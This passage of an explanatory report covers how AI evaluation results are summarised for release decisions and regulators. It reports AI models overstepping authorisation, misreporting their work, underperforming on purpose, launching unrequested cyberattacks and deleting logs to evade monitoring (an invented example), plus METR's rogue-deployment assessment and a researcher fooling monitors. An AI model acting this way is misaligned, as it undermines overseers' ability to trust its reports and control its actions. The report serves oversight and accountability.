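To see how much this matters in practice, they built a matrix for 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections did tend to be rarer (rank correlation −0.81), but the matrix never put an infection in a higher category than one with a greater calculated risk. Wrong rankings appeared only after they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

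In the real data, the grid did have a different fault, because its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. This may be the more serious problem for a summary of AI evaluations, since a board could give two threats equal attention just because both cells are green. If the board insists on a grid, the writer can at least print the estimated range for each threat in its cell.

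### Words for probability

People prefer to describe uncertainty in words, but readers interpret the same words very differently. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this by defining its terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that tested whether the public understood these terms as intended. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, asking participants to read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each was meant to convey.

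In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the probability range printed beside each term. Printing the range raised the share of estimates that matched the definition from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". The gains for "likely" and "unlikely" were smaller.

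Even with the IPCC's ranges in front of them, most people gave estimates that didn't match. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, that some may have let their own beliefs about the climate affect their answers. Another cause is that the IPCC's definitions are more extreme than what people normally mean by the words. When Budescu's team re-analysed the British and Australian answers using definitions based on normal usage, about 40% matched, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions.

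These results suggest that a glossary at the back of an AI summary will do little good. The range should appear beside the word every time, as in "very unlikely (under 5%)". Budescu would also let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65% to 75%)". Leaving out the numbers weakens the strongest warnings most. If assessors write that a model will "very likely" help a criminal group and mean 95%, a board member who reads it as 70% will think the danger much less certain than the assessors do.

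### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Writers sometimes leave out ranges for fear of losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

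The sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large effect. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers, but the second experiment didn't reproduce this. The range reduced trust in the number by only 0.17 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance, and had almost no effect on trust in the writers.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% made the number seem at most slightly less trustworthy and did not affect trust in its source. Saying only that the number was uncertain reduced trust in both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that ranges also had little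 effect on trust in projections of deaths.

A vague caveat such as "these results are subject to uncertainty" is a poor choice for a summary because it doesn't tell readers how uncertain the result is, and it may make them trust the writer a little less.

Even when a summary gives a range, readers may not understand it. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, and found no significant difference in how uncertain people thought the number was. The readers had nothing to compare the range with. In an AI summary, the writer can compare it with the threshold by adding "the whole range is below the limit" or "the range includes the limit".

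The participants in these studies were members of the public reading about the climate, unemployment or disease, so the findings may not hold for officials or board members reading AI evaluations. Officials may be more used to ranges, and they can ask the assessors questions, but they may also have less time and stronger views about what the answer should be. A developer can test its own page with little effort by asking ten colleagues who haven't seen the results to read it and estimate each danger. If their estimates differ widely from the assessors', the page needs rewriting.

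### A sheet that compares nine companies

A summary for a single decision needs to cover only one model, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has to compare companies. For its twice-yearly index, it gives evidence sheets to seven experts, who grade nine companies in six domains. The sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations has a column for each company's flagship model and a row for each of five kinds of risk. The fullest cells give the developer's verdict and reasons, the tests and methods it used, and whether it tested the same version that it released.

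The row for biological and chemical risk shows what this layout does well.

| Model | Developer's verdict, as recorded on the sheet |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Threshold for novel weapons not reached; hard to be confident about known ones, so strong protections apply |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, but below Critical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the alert threshold |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
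| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test results but no risk level |
| DeepSeek V4, GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No details of any evaluation |

The sheet lets readers see at a glance gaps that would take hours to find in nine separate model reports. It also shows which companies changed a model after the final round of safety tests, which readers of a long report could easily miss. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it described the changes, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested.

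But putting verdicts side by side makes them look more comparable than they are. OpenAI's and Meta's "high" ratings, for example, come from different policies. Some of the details in the Gemini 3.1 Pro column come from a report on the older Gemini 3 Pro, but readers learn this only from the notes. The sheet also describes tests more fully than results. It lists nine items under OpenAI's biology and chemistry testing but doesn't give GPT-5.5's scores on them, so a panel member might give a company credit for the length of its list.

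The columns go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 sheet had a column for each of eight companies, and by summer 2026 all eight columns covered a different model. The new edition of the index came out in July but uses evidence only up to 3 June, and Anthropic released Fable 5 later in June.

### What the grades hide

For the risk assessment domain, the panel reduced this sheet and five others to one letter grade per company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four companies failed. The three companies with a C+ had different strengths. Two reviewers thought that OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and scheming. Google DeepMind reported its results in slightly less detail. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads this domain, but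 the letter grades don't show that.

The letter grades also don't show whether reviewers disagreed. Reviewers choose their own weights for the six indicators, and the Institute publishes only the average of their grades. Four reviewers who all give a C produce the same average as two who give an A and two who give an F, but in the second case a reader would want to know what they disagreed about.

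Small differences can also look important. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. The index's table shows a C for the company, with an arrow marking a fall from its previous C+, but 2.28 is still a C+ in the text. Raising one reviewer's grade in a single domain by a full letter could have removed the fall.

The grade covers only testing and disclosure, so the worst mistake would be to read it as a measure of danger. A company could earn an A for excellent tests of a very dangerous model. The Institute also can't verify companies' claims and has to trust them.

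The written findings of the Summer 2026 edition are more useful to a decision-maker than the grades, because a regulator could act on any of the findings but would find it hard to act on a grade. Overall, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The edition identifies three nearly universal gaps in risk assessment. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model in its column, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Companies also say little about the risks of using new models internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

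### One page for an invented model

The page below is for Larch 2, an invented model that its developer wants to release as build 44. If the model succeeds at the key step of a ransomware attack more than 35% of the time, the developer's policy limits its agent tools to verified customers.

| | Cyber | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on 20 March | Offer agent tools to all customers, or only to verified ones? | Release with the biology filter, or delay? | Let the model work unsupervised inside the company? |
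| Threat | Five amateurs shut down a hospital network | A novice makes a known biological weapon | The model evades the company's monitoring |
| Verdict | Limit not reached: 22% success at the key step. The whole range (14% to 30%) is below the limit | Cannot rule out meaningful help, so treat the threshold as reached | Very unlikely (under 5%) in the next six months |
| Confidence | High: 400 attempts, and an outside institute checked the scoring | Low: no laboratory trial of this model | Low: the model often notices that it is being tested |
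| Strongest sign of danger | The previous model managed only 9% | Beat experts at laboratory troubleshooting, 61% to 40% | Deleted its own logs in 2 of 500 simulated tasks |
| Strongest sign of safety | Failed all 10 attempts at a complete attack | With the previous model, 4 of 30 novices succeeded in a trial, against 3 of 30 without it | The monitor caught both deletions |
| Not tested | Networks with active defenders | Chemical weapons | Tasks lasting more than a day |
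| Version and test date | Build 41, 2–20 February | Build 44, 9–13 March | Build 44, 9–16 March |
| Safeguards | Off in tests; monitoring on after release | Filter off for the verdict. With it on, expert testers needed 31 hours to get a harmful answer | Monitoring on |
| Dissent | None | One of five assessors wants a laboratory trial first | One of five puts the chance at 15% |
| What would change the verdict | More than 35% in a repeat test | A laboratory trial, or a quicker way past the filter | Any log deletion that the monitor misses |

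Suppose the writer leaves out the row with the version and test date. The cyber decision then looks like the easiest on the page, because the result is well below the limit, the assessors are confident and nobody disagrees, so the committee offers the agent tools to every customer.

The missing row would have shown that the cyber tests were run on build 41. Between builds 41 and 44, the developer trained the model further in writing code, which could easily make it better at hacking. If the committee had seen the mismatch, it could have limited the tools to verified customers for a week while testers repeated the tests. In this example, the repeat test gives 41%, which is nearly twice the figure on the page and above the limit, so under the developer's policy most customers should never have had the tools.

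Every statement left on the page is true, and the build number is probably somewhere in an annex, but the committee had no reason to look for it. A test date alone might not have been enough, because members would also have needed the date of the later training. If the page had shown the build numbers side by side, they could have spotted the problem without knowing anything about the model's training.

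## How developers use summaries to decide on release

A page like the one for Larch 2 is useful only if its readers can act on it. At OpenAI, a panel weighs the evidence and advises on release, and the chief executive decides. Anthropic relies on a longer document that covers all its leading models at once. Both companies held back models in 2026, and some of those decisions can be followed step by step.

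### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the Capabilities Report and, if the model has crossed a threshold, the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. The table shows who makes the final decision at each point, according to the framework OpenAI published in 2025.

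| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Whether the model has reached a level, and what to recommend. The chair settles disagreements | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
| Chief executive or designee | Whether to release the model, and how much residual risk to accept | The board |
| Board of directors | Whether to reverse a decision or order a different course | Nobody named in the framework |

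OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without it, and OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, so a release against the group's advice would be hard to keep secret inside the company.

That leaves the board as the only check on a chief executive who wants to release a model. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand. If the board objects after a release, OpenAI can withdraw the model from its own service but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

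In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every covered release. The difference may only be looser wording, because the November post also covers research and internal use. Anyone relying on the procedure should ask whether the group reviewed the particular model.

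It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's equivalent policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026. Under it, the company publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. A Risk Report covers several models, including ones that Anthropic hasn't released, whereas OpenAI's two reports concern a particular model and how people will get access to it.

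The 186-page August 2026 report covers two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic's researchers were already using Model 2 heavily. A summary written only for a public release would have come too late for the decision to use it internally. The report also describes a review that takes place before a model is used internally.

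Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can dispute one claim and check whether the conclusion still holds without it, which is harder with a table of scores. But no single score settles the decision, so more depends on who judges the argument. One reviewer is Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch mistakes but is not independent.

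In that report, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings, for AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. It also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changed how it governs and reviews Risk Reports. Readers comparing the August conclusions with earlier ones therefore need both versions of the thresholds, and older accounts of who signs off the reports may be out of date.

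The most disputed change in version 3.0 is to what Anthropic must do after a bad result. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out this criticism and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If Calvin is right, an unfavourable Risk Report now gives Anthropic a reason to pause but doesn't oblige it to.

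The roadmap goals are easier for outsiders to check. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters that would match everyone in its public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has met or changed, reports that the company finished on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success here too, but outsiders can compare the result with the goal's original wording.

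### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra took four weeks from the first public warning to the release.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence that OpenAI gave | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal tests and expert assessments, without scores. Verdict: "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
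| 18 August | Preliminary evidence about Astra, and the Hugging Face break-in | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Cyber benchmarks and expert-led tests. Verdict: Critical | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | A safety overview and a system card | Released Astra with its most advanced cyber functions restricted |

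OpenAI reached the August verdict after a few days of testing and published it the next day. It acted without waiting for proof, which is a sensible way to use "cannot rule out" because OpenAI could easily resume the paused work if later tests were reassuring, but it couldn't undo a theft of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised more testing before any release.

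A news report soon left out the uncertainty in the verdict. On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, which OpenAI did not announce until two weeks later.

Fortune called OpenAI's two-week pause the first time the company had halted any part of development over safety. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, Astra and the Hugging Face incident, which involved a different model. Its September post ties the pause mainly to the incident. The pause on 7 August is a clearer example of a test result stopping work.

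By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

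One way for a model to reach Critical is to do this across "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the announcement describes success against only a few. OpenAI may have had other evidence, and the gap matters less than it would if OpenAI had judged the model safe, because overestimating its capability would lead to too many precautions.

The evidence for the safeguards deserves more scrutiny. When OpenAI tested ways to get around Astra's cyber refusals, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring to catch such users, but the announcement doesn't include a success rate for the refusals, filters and monitoring combined.

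OpenAI also published no standard for the safeguards to meet. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it designated Astra, it had described many new safeguards but had not published a new version of the framework. It said only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard that a critic had already found unclear.

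The two verdicts and the release announcement don't show which body made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the board's committee looked at the case. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical verdict. It said that new safety requirements were in place by then, but it didn't say who had checked them.

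Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own systems. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, but OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later.

### When an outside test points the other way

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave each model very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

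The same overview reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the model could underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI told it to. This hardly affects the Critical verdict, which depends on high scores that a model can't reach by holding back. But good behaviour is easier to fake than high scores, so the zero attempts are weaker evidence than they look.

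AISI published its own study on 28 September. Vanguard reports that, in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The two sets of tests differed, so both results may be correct. But a committee that saw only OpenAI's results would have concluded that the newer model was less likely to attack a system without permission, and would have concluded the opposite from AISI's alone. The release page should therefore have room for both sets of results.

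### A model held back for its behaviour

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

A table of misuse capabilities might not show either of these faults. A model could be no better than its predecessor at biology or hacking and still delete files without permission, or claim to have run a check it had skipped. If the committee's page had covered only cyber and biological misuse, GPT-6.1 Astra might have looked ready for release.

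The page therefore needs a row for behaviour in ordinary work. The row could give the share of tasks in which the model went beyond its instructions, the share in which it misreported what it had done, and the same figures for the model already on sale. Jain's statement includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra was from the bar, or whether it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using.

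OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training its most capable systems, without internet access, after another pause. The next day, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. This brings its method closer to Anthropic's use of numbered claims.

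HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that at the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. Amodei called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded safety concern had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve its protection against theft and its alignment standards, and might wait longer if progress was poor. The new model didn't exist yet, so no evaluation of it could have informed the decision. A summary for a decision this early has to predict what the next model will be able to do and compare that with the safeguards that will be ready in time.

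### Developers judging their own products

One objection is that the company chooses the tests, writes the summary, decides whether the result is good enough, and earns money from the release. Even staff acting in good faith may find it easier to accept a doubtful result than to ask for another month of tests when they expect a launch next week. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

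Clear written commitments would limit this freedom, but most are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, all then at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, according to the revised version of the study.

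| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse. Better risk analysis may need new science, but a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor by copying what banks already do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. For most companies, Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell who made the final decision or who could veto it.

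Many companies also leave the decision for later by writing that they "may consider" a pause. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company hasn't set that limit, its committee can approve a release after almost any evaluation result without breaking a commitment.

These scores measure written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The scoring also takes judgement, and the criteria follow a model of risk management that one of the researchers had helped to propose, though more generous scoring would probably not turn 18% into a good score. Several companies have since updated their frameworks.

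Developers reasonably reply that they can test a model months before outsiders get access, switch off its safeguards and see its training data. They also act quickly. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of its first worrying results, and when it suspected that a benchmark was contaminated, it had the expertise to build a replacement within weeks.

Developers can also point to decisions that cost them money. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed Anthropic's costly choices, including delaying Mythos and using very strict biology filters. He accepted that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each, and thezvi agrees that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

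These cases show that bad results can delay a release, but not how often companies released on schedule despite bad results, because a company rarely announces that it considered a delay and decided against one. In each case, the company that imposed the delay could also end it whenever it judged that it had done enough.

OpenAI acknowledges that competition makes such decisions harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company proposed shared capability limits on 1 December. OpenAI also said that its own pause had put it at a disadvantage and that it hadn't known whether rivals applied comparable standards. Under the proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But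 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify those OpenAI has published.

### What METR learned from inside four companies

METR tried an arrangement between self-assessment and external testing for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally.

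METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

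Nobody could have reached that conclusion from public tests alone. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful only if the model needs that reasoning for difficult work and hasn't learned to make it look innocent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies provided information on both points, which an outsider with ordinary access would have had to guess. Details of the models' architecture showed that they couldn't reason at length without writing it down, and the companies stated that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

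A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR therefore thinks current models, whose reasoning is visible, would find it very hard to do the same. A release page with only "monitoring on" would have left out both findings.

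METR assessed how each company used AI over a period, rather than a single model on its release date. This approach suits risks that begin with internal use, which may start long before a release, but it is less suited to urgent release decisions. The assessment ended in mid-March and the public report came out in May, while OpenAI released Astra to customers only four weeks after the first warning. Outside assessors could work faster if they already had access when the first warning came.

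The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on some earlier agreements. The companies still decided which of their confidential information METR could publish. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response.

METR acknowledges how much it still depended on the companies' goodwill. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered a great deal to the conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without an announcement before it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked what METR was finding could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part.

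## How governments and regulators use summaries

METR could study the four companies only because they agreed to it. Governments can sometimes require companies to cooperate, but they differ in what they can demand and how early. The EU gets the fullest account of a new model, though possibly not until the model is on sale. American states mostly get a short public summary. The US federal government can test a model before release, but only if the company volunteers it.

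### What the EU's AI Office receives

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to write a Safety and Security Model Report before they put one of their most advanced models on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The table lists the main contents that the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires, and how an official could use each one.

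| Part | What the company supplies | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Capabilities, training method, the versions on sale, and the standing instructions given to the model | Check that the company tested the version it sells |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risk is acceptable and with what safety margin, what would make that untrue, and how the company decided | Hold the company to its own conditions |
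| Evaluations | All relevant results, with scoring, elicitation and any human baselines, and at least five random samples from each test | Look for faults that the score hides |
| Safeguards | Each safeguard and its limits, and the risk with and without safeguards | See how far the verdict depends on them |
| Outside reviews | Independent evaluators' reports, or a justification for having none | Compare their findings with the company's |
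| Next six months | How the company plans to develop the model, and how future versions may differ | Prepare for the next report |

The second row is the most useful to officials because the company has to state in advance what would overturn its verdict. The company has to update the report if any of those things happens, if the model's abilities change materially, if a serious incident undermines the verdict, or if new research shows that the tests were misleading. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update needs a version number and a list of changes.

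Five samples from each test may be too few to reveal scoring errors. If the scoring software wrongly marked 10% of a model's attempts as failures, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those attempts (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 samples would have a chance of more than 99%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so whenever a low score is the main reason for calling a model safe.

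The AI Office sees the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It doesn't approve the release, since the company only has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report at once. The interim report has to cover the reasons for proceeding and any change in the wider risks, but not the test results. Until the full report arrives, officials may know why the company considers its model safe enough but be unable to check the evidence.

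Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it reads the reports.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, ask for corrections, restrict a model's availability and impose penalties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

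Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a formal request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation. A vague passage in a Model Report can therefore lead first to a binding request and then to an evaluation by the AI Office.

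The Commission sent its first requests in late August. According to Nemko Digital, the safety questions covered how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions concern companies' practices rather than their models' scores. That is a sensible place to start, because a low score means little if outside evaluators had poor access or the company ignored their findings.

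Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission sent safety questions to about 10 companies and separate copyright questions to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, and that the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law.

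The AI Office may have too few staff to use all the information it can now request. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about four staff for each company that received safety questions. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the safety unit alone. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

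### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish the kind of release summary described in the section "Laying out the summary for decision-makers". They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but generally must describe what they removed and why. The law doesn't require elicitation details, human baselines or sample answers, so a summary can comply and still leave readers unable to interpret a score.

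California's SB 53 covers internal use of models, which can begin long before an EU Model Report is due. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, so a careless public summary can have legal consequences.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits from 2028. The last column of the table shows the federal arrangement described in the next section.

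| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents | Several federal agencies |
| Contents | Full Model Report | Summary of risk assessments, results and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same as California's | The model itself |
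| Timing | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release; internal use every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | By release, from 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Up to 30 days before release |
| Publicity | Confidential, though the company may publish a summary | Release summary is public | Release summary is public | None required |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

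A company can write one document for several of these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the requirements of the EU's Code with those of SB 53, though METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either.

### Government testing

Officials can check a company's summary against tests a government runs itself. In the United States, CAISI does much of this work through voluntary agreements. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the results were well below the published claims, which shows why a second source is useful. AISI does similar work in Britain.

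The American government then added a review with a more formal trigger. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring cyber capability and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

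AI companies agreed to the detailed framework at the White House in August, but the administration chose not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are both state of the art and a risk to national security. Nolan also cites a person familiar with the briefing who said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies should submit a model as close to its final form as possible. The government is then more likely to test the version customers will get, but companies have little time to fix any problems it finds.

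The framework apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that most worry US federal officials. An official who relied only on this review would know very little about open-weight models compared with closed ones.

Twenty-eight organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted in their letter (ARI, 2026) that some parts may have to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and that sharing them with only the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About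 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

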